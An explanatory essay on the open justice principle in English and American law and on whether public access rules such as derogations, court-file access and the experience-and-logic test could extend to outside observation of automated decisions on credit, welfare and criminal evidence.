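# Open justice and the public observation of AI decisions about people

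## What open justice is and what it could mean for AI decisions

Open justice is the principle that courts should sit, give reasons and keep records in a way the public can observe, unless there is good cause for an exception. In most courtrooms, anyone may walk in, watch and tell others what happened. The principle developed in the common law, which English judges built case by case, and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also recognises it.

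Software now makes decisions that can affect people as much as a court judgment, such as whether someone gets a loan, keeps a welfare payment or is suspected of fraud. A decision counts as automated when software makes it, or settles it in practice, without a human deciding the individual case. There is no hearing for the public to attend. The question is whether rules like those of the courts could still let third-party observers (people such as journalists and researchers, who neither make the decision nor are subject to it) see how these decisions are made, and what would have to stay hidden.

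### How courts let the public in

The public can follow a court's work by attending and reporting on hearings, reading the court's published reasons, and obtaining documents from the case. The Transparency and Open Justice Board's *Key Objectives* (2025), a policy statement from a judicial body for England and Wales, set out what this requires in practice. Hearings require an advance list with the parties' names and the general nature of the case, seats for the press, a video link where the court has one, and a transcript for those who pay the fee.

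A hearing counts as public if the doors are open, even if nobody attends, but locking the public out can invalidate the decision. In *Open Justice*, Nicklin (2025), the High Court judge who chairs the Board, recalls that the Court of Appeal quashed the decision of an employment tribunal that sat behind a door with a coded lock.

Published reasons let someone who was not in the room see how the judge got from the evidence to the result. A century ago, spectators had less need to see the documents, because they heard the witnesses speak and the lawyers read the papers aloud. Nicklin (2026) describes in *Open Justice and the Missing Dimension* how the judge in a modern civil case reads much of the evidence and argument beforehand, and the lawyers argue at speed by reference to texts the spectator has never seen. The spectator can still attend but cannot follow the case. Nicklin sees the same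 danger in cases that courts now decide on paper or online. Automated decisions go further in this direction, because everything is in the file and there is no hearing to attend.

Courts justify openness by what it achieves. The Board's *Response to Public Engagement on the TOJ Board's Key Objectives* (2025) takes two main purposes from *Dring*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling. Openness holds judges to account for their decisions, and it lets the public understand how the system works and why courts decide as they do. Nicklin's 2025 speech gives a more practical list from Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice. According to that list, openness shows people that judges are impartial, reduces ill-informed comment, and gives everyone in the courtroom a reason to behave well. Press reports during a trial can also bring forward evidence that nobody would otherwise have offered.

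Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, based his case for publicity mainly on that last point. A judge has power over others and the ordinary human motives for misusing it. Other checks, such as appeal, work only as far as people know what the judge did, so they depend on publicity. Bentham called publicity "the very soul of justice" and "the keenest spur to exertion". Lord Shaw quoted the passage in the House of Lords case *Scott & Anor v Scott* (1913). Judges still repeat it, and *To be heard in the dining hall…*, an ICLR essay for the case's centenary, includes an extract that illustrates this.

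The writings on evidence in Bentham's *The Works, Volume VI*, a posthumous edition of 1843, list publicity among the means of keeping witnesses truthful, alongside punishment, shame and interrogation. Bentham recommends publicity "to most purposes and on most occasions", but privacy "to some purposes and on some occasions".

Only part of this argument applies to software. A scoring formula returns the same number whether or not anyone is watching, so publicity can spur only the people who commission, build and run the system. The other half of the argument, that no check can operate on what nobody knows, applies in full.

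### How courts limit publicity

Lawyers call a justified exception to open justice a derogation. The usual ones differ in how much they take away.

| Derogation | What outsiders lose | What they can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymising | The name and identifying details of a party or witness | The hearing, the evidence and the reasons |
| Delaying | Early access, for example to a witness statement before anyone has relied on it in court | The same material, later |
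| Redacting | Passages of a judgment or document, or a confidential exhibit | The rest of the text |
| Closing part of a case | Whatever the court hears in private | The open part and, usually, a public judgment |
| Admitting accredited reporters only | A seat for the general public | Whatever the reporters may publish |

The *Key Objectives* ask courts that must sit in private to consider letting in "limited individuals" under conditions. These are typically accredited journalists, whom English family courts already admit to many private hearings.

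Under guidance from 2012 that the Board follows, any derogation from open justice must be strictly necessary for the proper administration of justice and go no further than its purpose needs. Whoever wants it has to prove the need with "clear and cogent evidence". The two sides cannot agree to one themselves, because the right to open justice belongs to the public. Good grounds include national security, the interests of children and of adults who lack mental capacity, weighty privacy interests, and trade secrets. Confidentiality alone is rarely enough, unless the lawsuit exists to protect the secret and an open trial would defeat that purpose. Embarrassment carries little weight, because judges treat it as a consequence of open justice.

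Even the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by British public bodies and deals mostly with secret material, publishes some of its judgments. Ordinary courts do not always follow the principle of open justice, and according to *Update on the Transparency and Open Justice Board* (Nicklin, 2026), the Board is now grading each part of the court system green, amber or red against its objectives.

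Open justice in English law covers bodies that exercise the judicial power of the state, so it does not bind a credit bureau or a welfare office. Nicklin stresses that it serves scrutiny of judges' work and gives no general route to information. Someone could still borrow its derogations, which courts have already tried, for automated decisions, but the presumption of openness behind them would need a separate justification. In one respect, that justification is harder to find than it is for courts, because two companies that want to avoid publicity can take their dispute to private arbitration, while a person who needs a welfare payment has nowhere else to apply. Removing that person's name may not protect them either, because the remaining details can be enough to work out who they are (re-identification).

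### Explanation for one person, observation for everyone else

Public debate tends to use the word "transparency" for two different entitlements. One lets a person learn why a decision went against them. The other lets third parties learn how such decisions generally go and whether the people in charge are doing their job. A court can greatly expand one without changing the other.

In the clearest example, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, identified in the court papers only as CK, because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. CK asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people in her position are entitled to under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The firm claimed the information was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against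 the firm in 2019, but the firm supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna judges referred a series of questions to the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, recognising "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not make use of either. The judges suggested instead telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The explanation serves her right to contest the decision.

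The judges held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access where it would compromise a business secret. A firm that claims secrecy must instead give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see.

The ruling gives a right to an explanation only to the person whose data the firm processed, and the staff of a data protection authority are bound by professional secrecy about what they inspect. A journalist who suspected a scoring firm of marking down whole districts of a city could use the judgment only indirectly, by finding customers willing to demand their own explanations and pass them on. The public knows about CK's case because courts ordinarily work in public, and the only exception made in her case was to withhold her name.

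An accurate explanation can also miss what is wrong. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, points out that telling someone why a benefit claim failed may not reveal bias in the underlying data or the influence of the company that sold the software. A Spanish law article on the ruling, *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado*, gives the example of a home address, which may correlate with unpaid debts across a population but still be a bad guide to whether a particular applicant can pay. CK might learn that her address counted against her, but she would not learn how many of her neighbours had the same experience.

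Smith's scepticism goes further, and some of it also applies to observation. When a public body and several contractors each built part of a system, seeing a fault does not establish who is responsible for it, and outside observers still need somebody to complain to. Well-kept documentation can also be mistaken for compliance with the law.

### Four things an observer might look at

"Opening" an automated decision can mean disclosing quite different things. CK's case helps to distinguish them, because the Vienna court appointed an expert to list what she would need. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also included the scores the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after, so that she could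 check the information she was given.

The formula and the intervals are part of the *system*, as are the data a model learned from, its test results and the contracts behind it. An observer can use these to judge whether the factors are lawful or sensible, but not to find out what happened to any particular person.

The *decision record* holds the outcome in one case, the grounds, the information used, and who or what decided. It would include CK's own data and values. It is the closest equivalent to a judgment, and it exposes the person it concerns in much the same way.

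*Aggregate figures* count outcomes over many cases, such as refusals by district or age, or the share of decisions later overturned. The year of other people's scores on the expert's list would provide data for such counts. Aggregate figures can show a skewed pattern even when every individual record looks reasonable, but they won't show a gross mistake about one person. Courts are less of a model here than on the other points. The Law Society and the legal reform charity JUSTICE asked the Transparency and Open Justice Board to include court data in its remit. The Board agreed that such data mattered but called its disclosure a specialist area with many complications.

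An *event log* is a time-ordered record of what a system received, did and produced. The courtroom counterpart is the sound recording, which the Board wants every court to make routinely, partly because it ends disputes about what people said. CK had this kind of dispute. The information the firm gave her showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the difference. A log of what the firm sent to the phone operator, and when, would be the most direct evidence of which score was used.

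A derogation that suits one of these may be useless for another. For example, removing names does a great deal to protect privacy in a table of refusal rates, but little in a log that contains everything a person typed.

### Does public authority require publicity?

Up to this point openness has been a useful thing to have. Some political theorists make a stronger claim about public bodies, which is that decisions reached through machine learning lack democratic legitimacy unless they meet a requirement of publicity. (Machine learning is software that derives its own rule from past examples, where older programs followed rules that people wrote.)

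The argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that citizens have an interest in being treated as equals and also in *seeing* that they are, since people disagree about justice, make mistakes and misread the interests of others. Judges and officials apply laws that an elected assembly made. Citizens can check that they do so only if each decision rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and if the affected person and other relevant parties have access to those reasons.

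Machine learning has trouble with both. The police may fine a driver whose car they measured above the speed limit, but not somebody for owning a sports car, even if owners of sports cars speed more often. Statistical models are based on the second kind of reason. A reoffending score, for instance, measures how closely a defendant resembles people who were caught reoffending. Access is difficult because nobody can read a reason off the millions of numbers inside a neural network, the officials who use its output often have little idea how it works, and the vendor may keep other details secret.

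One reply is that human reasoning is partly hidden too. A police officer who recognises a suspect cannot say how. Officials decide by habit or stereotype, and the reasons they write down may not be their real ones. The theorists accept much of this, but answer that machine learning combines several kinds of opacity. They also argue that a fair comparison between people and machines looks at each step of a decision. For example, the public loses nothing if a roadside camera takes over a recognition task that officers never had to justify. The theorists settle for a weaker condition, under which individual decisions may stay opaque as long as the authority publicly explains why it adopted the system and has people decide appeals and give their reasons.

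Good reasons for adopting a system do not show that it treated anyone properly, and an appeal helps only those who bring one. The reply about hidden human reasoning is also weaker than it seems, because open justice never depended on seeing inside the judge's head. The Board asks only that an observer be able to compare the decision with the evidence and argument the judge had. Observers could make the same comparison for an automated decision without first working out what happens inside the model. They would need to know what information went in, which rules the authority was supposed to apply, what came out, and how similar cases were decided. Software is in one respect easier to examine than a judge, because an auditor with access to the system can run the same case again with a different address and see whether the answer changes.

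## When English courts let outsiders see the file

An observer needs the papers to compare a decision with the material behind it. English judges have argued for more than a century about when an outsider to a case may have them. They are fairly generous about access to what happens in court, but open justice gives outsiders almost no access to material on decisions made elsewhere.

### Mrs Scott's transcript

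Mrs Scott asked the Divorce Court to annul her marriage on the grounds that her husband was impotent, and the court heard the case in private at her request. According to Oxford University Press's extra material for a textbook, the court's doctor found that she was a virgin. Her husband denied the claim, never went to be examined and then withdrew his defence. In August 1911, Mrs Scott and her solicitor sent copies of the transcript to her husband's father, his sister and one other person because they believed he was giving people a false account of the case. A judge held them both in contempt, reasoning that an order for a private hearing permanently barred everyone from discussing it.

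The House of Lords reversed that ruling. In *Scott & Anor v Scott*, the Lord Chancellor, Haldane (1913), accepted that courts may sometimes sit in private, but only because publicity is a means of doing justice and must give way when it would defeat justice. His main example was a manufacturer who sues to protect a secret process and would lose the secret by proving the case in public. Anyone who wants a private hearing must show that justice could not be done without one, and the judge must treat the matter as "turning, not on convenience, but on necessity". Neither unsavoury evidence nor the agreement of both sides is enough. By that test the court should have heard the Scotts in public, since the evidence was short and simple.

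Earl Loreburn, who sat with Haldane, put the test slightly differently. He would also allow privacy where publicity would reasonably deter someone from coming to court, and he did not want a court to become "a place of moral torture". The Earl of Halsbury worried that such a broadly worded test would let individual judges find necessity wherever they liked.

Loreburn's ground applies easily to welfare. People who need a disability payment may not claim it if their neighbours can read the medical evidence. This is a good reason to hide claimants' identities, but a poor reason to hide how the office makes its decisions.

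Haldane also left some of the courts' work outside the rule. A judge who looked after a child or a mentally ill person as the court's ward was acting as a guardian and administrator, and settled disputes only incidentally. So even in 1913 the duty of openness covered deciding disputes between parties but not managing people's affairs.

### The asbestos files

The next leading case was about access to documents. In early 2017 the High Court held a six-week trial over who should pay to compensate workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The employers' insurers wanted a contribution from Cape, which had made asbestos boards. They alleged that Cape had known the risks and obscured them, which Cape denied. The two sides settled before the judge gave judgment.

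The Asbestos Victims Support Groups Forum then asked for everything used at the trial. The core documents alone filled about 17 lever arch files. The Forum expected the documents to show what the asbestos industry had known and how it had influenced the regulators who set safety standards, and thought this would help with other people's claims.

In *Cape Intermediate Holdings Ltd v Dring*, Hale (2019), giving the judgment of the Supreme Court, held that the written rules of court are a minimum and that every court has an inherent power to release material the parties placed before it. She rejected Cape's argument that the rules largely fixed what an outsider could have. Open justice serves accountability and public understanding, and both purposes require this power now that so much of a case is on paper. Access cannot be limited to the documents the judge actually read, because a careless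 judge would then be harder to check than a careful one.

Courts can release documents to outsiders, but outsiders have no right to receive them. They have to explain why they want the material and how seeing it would advance open justice. If they can, the judge weighs the material's value for that purpose against the harm that disclosure might do to the court's work or to other people's legitimate interests, such as privacy and commercial confidentiality. The outsider pays the reasonable expense of providing the documents, and should ask while the trial is still running, because finding the papers afterwards may take the parties more effort than the disclosure is worth.

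One rule lets outsiders ask for copies from "the records of the court". The Forum argued that this meant anything the parties had filed, but Hale read it as only what the court keeps for its own purposes, which is far less than the evidence. The court may also no longer have the papers, because staff destroy trial bundles (the sets of papers prepared for a hearing) if nobody collects them. A right to see automated decisions would face the same problem wherever the software saves the outcome and discards the inputs.

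The Forum kept its right to the witness statements, expert reports and written submissions that the Court of Appeal had ordered Cape to hand over, and the Supreme Court sent the rest of the request back to the High Court. Cape had objected that an interest in what the documents contained was different from an interest in open justice. The objection was fair, since the Forum wanted evidence about asbestos and the trial judge had never decided the case. The Supreme Court did not have to resolve it, because Cape had challenged only the court's power to make the order, not whether the order was right in principle.

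Later judges have still required outsiders to give a reason, but the requirement is easy to meet. In *Moss v The Upper Tribunal* (2024), Derek Moss wanted the written submissions from a freedom-of-information case to which he was not a party. The president of the tribunal's Administrative Appeals Chamber refused, and the Court of Appeal held that the refusal was wrong (Information Rights and Wrongs, *Non-party access to court documents*, 2024). Margetts and Hardy, in *Good reason or not?* (2025), read the judgment to mean that an outsider who can give no good reason must fail, but that the threshold is low. The submissions Moss wanted were also readily available, so providing them would not have been a burden.

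### The BBC and the private foster carer

Under Dring, an outsider who was more interested in the evidence than in the judge had some chance of seeing the file. The Court of Appeal removed most of that chance in July 2025.

In late 2021 a mother arranged for another woman to look after her two children. This was private fostering, which a parent sets up without the local council, though the council must oversee it. After about four months the carer told the council that she could no longer care for the children, and left them at school with their belongings. The council then went to the family court, which placed the children with a second carer. The case ended in August 2023.

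Separate events that did not involve the children led two BBC journalists to investigate the first carer and the council. In October 2024 the BBC asked for the court papers and permission to report from them, believing that the council had assessed the first carer and placed the children with her. Before the full hearing in December, it learned that the mother had placed them privately, and it rewrote its application. It now wanted to find out how the children had come to live with the carer, what they had been through, and how far the council had fulfilled its duty to protect them.

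Mrs Justice Lieven granted the request in January 2025. She weighed the children's privacy against the freedom to report, as judges have done since *In re S* (2004). She thought disclosure would add little to the harm, because the BBC already knew a good deal that it was free to publish. Evidence of serious failures by the council and of agencies not sharing information weighed in favour of disclosure. She also noted that private fostering hardly ever comes before a court, so more of the scrutiny has to come from the press.

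The children's guardian appealed. The BBC first opposed the appeal but then conceded, saying that continuing would cause the children undue harm. It agreed that the court should set the order aside because Lieven had given the children's rights too little weight. Carr, King and Warby (2025), in *In re HMP*, also wanted to correct what they saw as a more basic error. They thought Lieven should never have reached the balancing stage, because the request had nothing to do with open justice.

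They thought she was wrong to count councils and other agencies as part of a "family justice system" and then apply Dring to all of it. Open justice covers the work of courts, tribunals and their judges. Someone who obtains papers to scrutinise that work may incidentally learn how a council behaved, "but enabling such scrutiny is not itself a purpose" that justifies disclosure. The result might differ if the council's conduct were at issue in the case, but here the private arrangement was over before any court became involved. The judges thought the BBC's first application was reasonable given what it then believed, but said it should have withdrawn once it knew the facts. To pursue the story, it would need another route, such as the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

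Drawing the line there makes sense because people have to hand over intimate material to a family court. If any matter of public interest were enough to open the file, journalists could use their papers as a general archive. But Lieven also had a point that the appeal judges did not really answer. The less a court supervises an activity, the less the public can learn about it through open justice, so officials whom nobody checks remain the hardest to observe. Freedom of information is a poor substitute here because the Act has an exemption for other people's personal data, which makes up nearly all of a children's file.

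### Openness in an inquiry outside the courts

The Supreme Court had considered openness outside the courts eleven years earlier. Mr Kennedy, a journalist at *The Times*, wanted to know how the Charity Commission had conducted three inquiries into the Mariam Appeal, a fund founded by the politician George Galloway. He thought the Commission's two brief published reports left its evidence and reasoning unclear, so he asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commission relied on an exemption for papers that a public authority holds only because of an inquiry. That exemption applies even when disclosure would be in the public interest.

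Kennedy lost by five judges to two, but Mance (2014), in *Kennedy v The Charity Commission*, thought Kennedy had mostly chosen the wrong route. By exempting inquiry papers from the Act, Parliament had left their disclosure to other law and had not meant them to stay secret. The Charities Act required the Commission to increase public trust in charities, make them more accountable and pay attention to transparency. Mance read those duties against a common law presumption in favour of openness. He thought the Commission should answer a journalist who raised serious questions about its work unless it could show that something outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

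Lord Toulson went further and thought the reasons for open justice applied equally to people whom Parliament has put in charge of "quasi-judicial" inquiries and hearings, because the public has no other way of knowing whether they do the job properly. How much they must disclose would vary with the subject, and an inquiry held on paper or in confidence might disclose less.

Lord Carnwath, one of the two dissenters, would have held that the exemption for inquiry papers ended with the inquiry, so the Commission could then refuse Kennedy only under the other exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. He was wary of relying on the common law instead, because the Commission's role was "administrative, rather than judicial". Courts release their papers because they sit in public, and no such rule applies to the Commission. Mance agreed that judges cannot simply treat inquiries like court proceedings.

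These comments did not decide the case, because Kennedy had argued only from the Freedom of Information Act. They can guide later judges but do not bind them. Toulson has the better argument about reasons, and I think most readers of Bentham would agree, because an investigator who works in private has the same opportunities for abuse as a judge who does. But that reasoning applies to every official with power over others, and Toulson did not propose to go that far. Carnwath's view gives a clearer boundary and fits better with the Court of Appeal's later decision in HMP, although that case concerned a court's own file and the judges did not discuss Kennedy.

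### A benefit refusal, before and after an appeal

Suppose software at a benefits department compares a woman's bank records with her claim, concludes that she has undeclared savings and refuses to pay her. No official looks at the case. A reporter who has heard of several similar refusals asks the department for the decision records.

Open justice does not help at this stage, because the department does not exercise what Hale called "the judicial power of the state". It is a party to a possible dispute and has not judged one. The necessity test from Scott does not apply, because there is no public hearing from which the department would need an exception, and the balancing in Dring does not apply either. The reporter might argue that the software applied the law to the facts and settled what the woman was entitled to, much as a tribunal would. But an official who refuses a parking permit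 does the same, and Carnwath's objection applies to both. Even Toulson's wider view covers inquiries and hearings held under a statute, and the department held neither. Open justice would not cover a clerk's refusal either, so it makes no difference that a machine decided.

The department can be more open than the law requires. Toulson pointed out that a public body needs no special authority to tell people about its work, as long as it respects duties such as confidentiality. The reporter can also use the Freedom of Information Act, which might produce policies, contracts and totals but is less likely to produce the records themselves. The Act has exemptions for personal data and for information whose release would hinder the detection of crime, and a department could well claim the second for the signs of fraud its software looks for. It may also refuse a request that would cost too much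 to answer.

Suppose the woman appeals to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals. The tribunal exercises judicial power and can release what the two sides put before it. If she loses and appeals again on a point of law, the case goes to the same chamber of the Upper Tribunal that wrongly turned Moss away.

The outcome now depends heavily on the reason the reporter gives. A request to see how the department's software treats claimants looks like the BBC's second application and would probably fail, unless the appeal included a dispute about how the software worked. A request to understand why the tribunal accepted or rejected the software's finding about the savings fits both purposes in Dring. The same reporter could honestly have both reasons. If the reason is good enough, the tribunal weighs it against the woman's interest in keeping her bank records private, and it might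 release the department's written case with her details blacked out.

Even then the reporter may learn little about the software. A benefits tribunal can decide for itself whether the claimant qualifies, so the department may win or lose without explaining how the program reached its answer. The tribunal can't release papers on this ground if the department never filed them. The department can also concede before a hearing, which is good for the woman but leaves the reporter with no public proceedings to examine. And the tribunal has no record of people who don't appeal, who may well be the ones who found the refusal hardest to understand.

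### Publishing the papers without being asked

Moss and the Forum both had to go to court for their documents, but in a few courts an outsider no longer has to ask a judge. The Supreme Court ended its judgment in Dring by urging the people who write court rules to consider the problem. A trial scheme later began in the Commercial Court, the London Circuit Commercial Court and the Financial List, which hear large business disputes. It runs from 1 January 2026 until the end of 2027.

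Under rules published by the Ministry of Justice, parties must file certain documents on the public side of the court's electronic system once they have used them at a public hearing. Written arguments are due two clear days after the hearing starts, and witness statements and expert reports are generally due within 14 days of their use. Anyone may then obtain a copy without giving a reason. Parties need not file most of the underlying evidence, including exhibits to witness statements, unless they agree to file a particular document or the judge orders it because nobody could follow the hearing without it.

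A party that wants to withhold material must ask for an order before the filing deadline. The deadline then stops running until the judge decides whether to allow redactions, postpone filing or dispense with it. People mentioned in a document can also apply, though more formally, and an outsider can challenge any restriction. The Judiciary of England and Wales' guidance note *Access to Public Domain Documents Pilot* (2025) explains that parties do the filing because this takes little court time and prevents court staff from accidentally publishing something private. The judges planned to review the scheme after six months and extend it to other business courts if it worked.

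A critic in the Solicitors Journal objects that this lets people see documents without showing that open justice is engaged, which Dring, Moss and HMP all require. This objection seems legally weak to me, because Hale said expressly that rules of court may grant a right of access, and the scheme covers only material already used in public. The journal's other, stronger objection is that a person whom a witness merely mentions has to apply to the court to keep their details out of view, even though they did not choose to be in the case and may not know about it.

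The scheme is part of a larger programme at the Transparency and Open Justice Board, which dates from 2024. Nicklin describes another trial, in which the Court of Appeal's live-streaming page links to the written arguments in selected cases. It depended on one busy member of the court office doing a lot of extra work. Tribunals are further behind, and employment tribunals, for example, have no rule giving the public the main statements of each side's case. For now, a member of the public can download the arguments in a contract dispute between two banks but has to persuade a judge to release those in a benefit appeal. People who answered the Ministry of Justice's *Call for Evidence* (2025) wanted the same procedures everywhere and lower charges, because the price of documents puts people off.

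### What a statute would have to add

Parliament could extend openness to the original refusal, but telling departments to follow the courts' principle would not be enough. The purposes in Dring concern judges, and after HMP they do not include scrutiny of a department. A statute would have to state that its aim is scrutiny of the department and the software. Mance found a presumption of disclosure in the Charities Act's fairly general duties of accountability, which suggests that such duties can achieve a lot. But Carnwath saw no fair comparison between them and an enforceable right, so it would be safer for the new statute to include one.

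The statute would also have to require a record. In court, the parties and the judge produce one as the case proceeds, through claims, statements and reasons. For a department, the statute would have to specify what its software must save about each decision (the inputs, the version of the rules, the outcome and any human involvement) and for how long. Otherwise, even a generous right of access could have no records to apply to.

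The commercial pilot offers a workable procedure, in which the holder of the documents publishes them by a deadline and has to justify any exception. But its protections, which suit companies with lawyers, would serve benefit claimants badly. Few claimants would know they had to object, and some would avoid claiming if they thought the public might read their file, which is the deterrent effect that worried Loreburn. So the department itself would have to protect claimants before it released anything. It could routinely publish its rules and totals, and release individual records only after removing identifying details or under conditions on their use.

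Somebody independent would then have to check what the department withheld. Under Kennedy's common-law route, a court would do this through judicial review, which examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Carnwath thought this slower and more expensive than going to the Information Commissioner, who reviews refusals under the Freedom of Information Act for free and can consider the facts as well as the law. That difference could decide whether the right is of any use to a reporter who is investigating a dozen refused benefit claims and has no legal budget.

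## The American right of access and its extension to algorithms

English open justice applies only to courts because it is a rule about judicial power. American judges based their version on freedom of speech, which restrains every branch of government, so in principle it can also cover decisions made by agencies. Several lawyers argue that it should also apply when an agency uses software.

### Four trials for one murder

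In 1976 a Virginia court convicted a man named Stevenson of murdering a hotel manager. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because the trial judge should not have admitted a bloodstained shirt. The second trial ended in a mistrial when a juror dropped out and the court had no substitute. The third also ended in a mistrial, apparently because a potential juror had read about the case in a newspaper and told the others. When the fourth began in September 1978, Stevenson's lawyer asked the judge to close the courtroom to the public. Neither the prosecutor nor the two reporters present objected, and the judge agreed. The reporters' newspaper challenged the closure later that day and lost. The next day, with the courtroom still closed, the judge threw out the prosecution's evidence and acquitted Stevenson.

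The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a public trial, but it lists the rights of the accused, and in 1979 the Supreme Court held that only the accused could rely on that guarantee. The newspaper therefore relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, and won in the Supreme Court in *Richmond Newspapers, Inc. v. Virginia* (1980). Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the freedom to report on trials would mean little if judges could exclude the public whenever they liked. Seven of the eight justices who took part accepted that the public had a right to attend, although no single opinion had the support of a majority. The eighth, Rehnquist, found no such right in the Constitution.

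The opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, show that some of the justices already wondered how far the right would extend. Justice Stevens called the case a "watershed" because the Court had never before squarely protected the gathering of news, only its publication. Justice Brennan warned that the new right could expand without limit, since almost any information helps citizens judge their government. He proposed two limits. A claim would be stronger where the public had long been able to attend, because a lasting tradition suggests that openness has worked. Judges should also ask whether access matters to the particular process, because the public has some interest in everything the government does.

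### Experience and logic

The Supreme Court turned Brennan's restraints into a general test in *Press-Enterprise Co. v. Superior Court of California for the County of Riverside* (1986). California had accused Robert Diaz, a nurse, of killing 12 patients with a heart drug. A magistrate heard the evidence in private for 41 days to decide whether Diaz should stand trial, then refused to give a newspaper company the transcript.

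Judges applying the test consider "experience", meaning whether the place and process have historically been open to the public, and "logic", meaning whether public access plays "a significant positive role" in how the process works. The majority found that preliminary hearings met both criteria. Courts had mostly held them in public since at least 1807, when so many people came to Aaron Burr's treason hearing that it had to move to a larger hall. The hearings worked much like trials, and they were often the public's only chance to watch, because most defendants sent for trial then pleaded guilty. Observers were also more valuable because there was no jury to guard against a biased judge or an overzealous prosecutor.

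Grand juries, which also screen criminal charges, fail the test. They have traditionally met in secret, and the Court thought they could not work otherwise.

Once the right applies, a judge can close a proceeding only after making specific findings on the record that closure is essential to protect a more important interest and goes no further than that interest requires. A defendant who fears an unfair trial must show a "substantial probability" that publicity would cause one, that closure would prevent it and that no milder measure would be enough. The Court considered California's "reasonable likelihood" test too weak. The American standard is close to Haldane's necessity test in the Scott case but puts more weight on written findings that a higher court can check.

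Stevens dissented this time. He pointed out that the public had no right to attend pretrial hearings when the states adopted the First Amendment, so the majority was relying on later practice. That reliance makes the ruling more useful for new procedures, because their history need not go back to the eighteenth century. The majority also mentioned in a footnote that some state courts had opened pretrial proceedings with no historical counterpart because those proceedings were important to the trial that followed.

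### Watching a subway fine

From 1966 until 1986, anyone who contested a citation for breaking New York's subway rules did so in the criminal court, where the public could watch. The city's Transit Authority then opened its own Transit Adjudication Bureau to relieve the court and collect more fines. Police officers could send a rider to either the court or the bureau. The bureau held 19,028 hearings in person in 2008. An outsider could attend one that year only if the rider agreed twice, once at the door and again in the hearing room, and the rider could refuse without giving a reason.

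The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) wanted to hear police officers testify. According to the NYCLU, police stopped and questioned 2,474 subway riders in 2003 and 38,552 in 2007, and 88 percent of the people they stopped were black or Latino. One of its clients had received a summons for filming an arrest on a platform with a phone, although the rules allowed it.

The Transit Authority argued that agencies like its bureau barely existed when the First Amendment was written, so no tradition of openness could apply to them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected this argument in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. New York City Transit Authority* (2011, amended January 2012). It looked at the job the bureau did. Decisions about whether a rider had broken a rule had been made in public for twenty years, and moving them to a different office did not change that.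 Otherwise a legislature could get around the Constitution by giving an old function to a new institution. The logic question was just as easy, because the bureau found facts and applied law and could go wrong in the same ways as a trial.

The Authority's best argument was that some riders would rather pay than discuss a medical condition or their poverty in front of strangers. Earl Loreburn had a similar worry in the Scott case. But the Authority had no studies or other evidence that this would happen, and the judges refused to restrict the right based on a guess. The bureau can still close a particular hearing if it identifies an overriding interest that publicity would probably harm, closes no more than necessary, considers alternatives and records findings that support the closure. Letting riders exclude observers without giving a reason met none of these conditions.

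The judges limited their ruling because they thought it would be "foolhardy" to announce a rule for administrative proceedings in general. They also left open whether the state could go on exempting the bureau's records from its freedom-of-information law, so observers gained the right to attend hearings but not necessarily to see the files.

### Two answers on deportation

The same test had produced opposite results a few years earlier. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government closed some deportation hearings, and newspapers in Michigan and New Jersey sued. In 2002 the Sixth Circuit held in *Detroit Free Press* that the public had a right to attend such hearings, while the Third Circuit held in *North Jersey Media Group* that the public had no such right. The Second Circuit noted that both courts had asked about experience and logic.

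The Third Circuit thought that judges answering the logic question should also consider the harm openness does. Openness does some good almost everywhere, so if judges considered only the benefits, the public could attend nearly anything. The Second Circuit replied that judges already consider harm when they ask whether openness plays a "significant positive role."

When courts consider harm affects what the government must prove. If they consider it in deciding whether the right exists, the government may win with a general prediction that openness is dangerous, but if they consider it mainly when someone asks to close a hearing, the government has to show the danger in that hearing. A welfare agency that says fraudsters will exploit its software if anyone learns how it works would much prefer the first approach, which is the Third Circuit's.

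### Software in the courtroom

The case for extending the right of access to software is easiest to make for programs used in criminal trials, where the right is strongest. In *The First Amendment Case for Public Access to Secret Algorithms*, Eidelman (2018) argues for access to programs that analyse DNA. When a sample from a knife handle or a purse strap is tiny, damaged and mixed with other people's DNA, a laboratory cannot simply compare it with a suspect's profile. The program instead calculates how much more likely the observed mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a random person had. The result depends on assumptions, such as how many people's DNA is in the sample, which vary between programs.

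A California jury convicted Billy Ray Johnson of 24 crimes, including several rapes, in a case that relied on a statistic from DNA-analysis software. A witness to one of the alleged crimes had described a light-skinned Hispanic man with green eyes, but Johnson is black and has brown eyes. The companies behind two of the most popular programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, treated the details of how they work as trade secrets, although less popular programs were free and open for anyone to inspect. Eidelman argues that when the government uses an algorithm as evidence in a criminal trial, the defendant and the public should both be able to examine it, partly because outside audits would catch mistakes.

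Spectators at a trial already hear what the jury hears, including the statistic and an expert's account of it. A right to attend may not cover source code that neither side brings to court. The better argument for access is that cross-examination in open court normally lets the public see how well an expert's opinion holds up, and nobody can properly cross-examine an expert about a calculation they are not allowed to inspect.

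*Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) applies the same reasoning to bail and sentencing hearings, where American judges often see a computer-generated risk score for the defendant. Courts have already held that the public may attend both kinds of hearing. Bloch-Wehba argues that hiding how the score is calculated defeats the purpose of letting the public attend.

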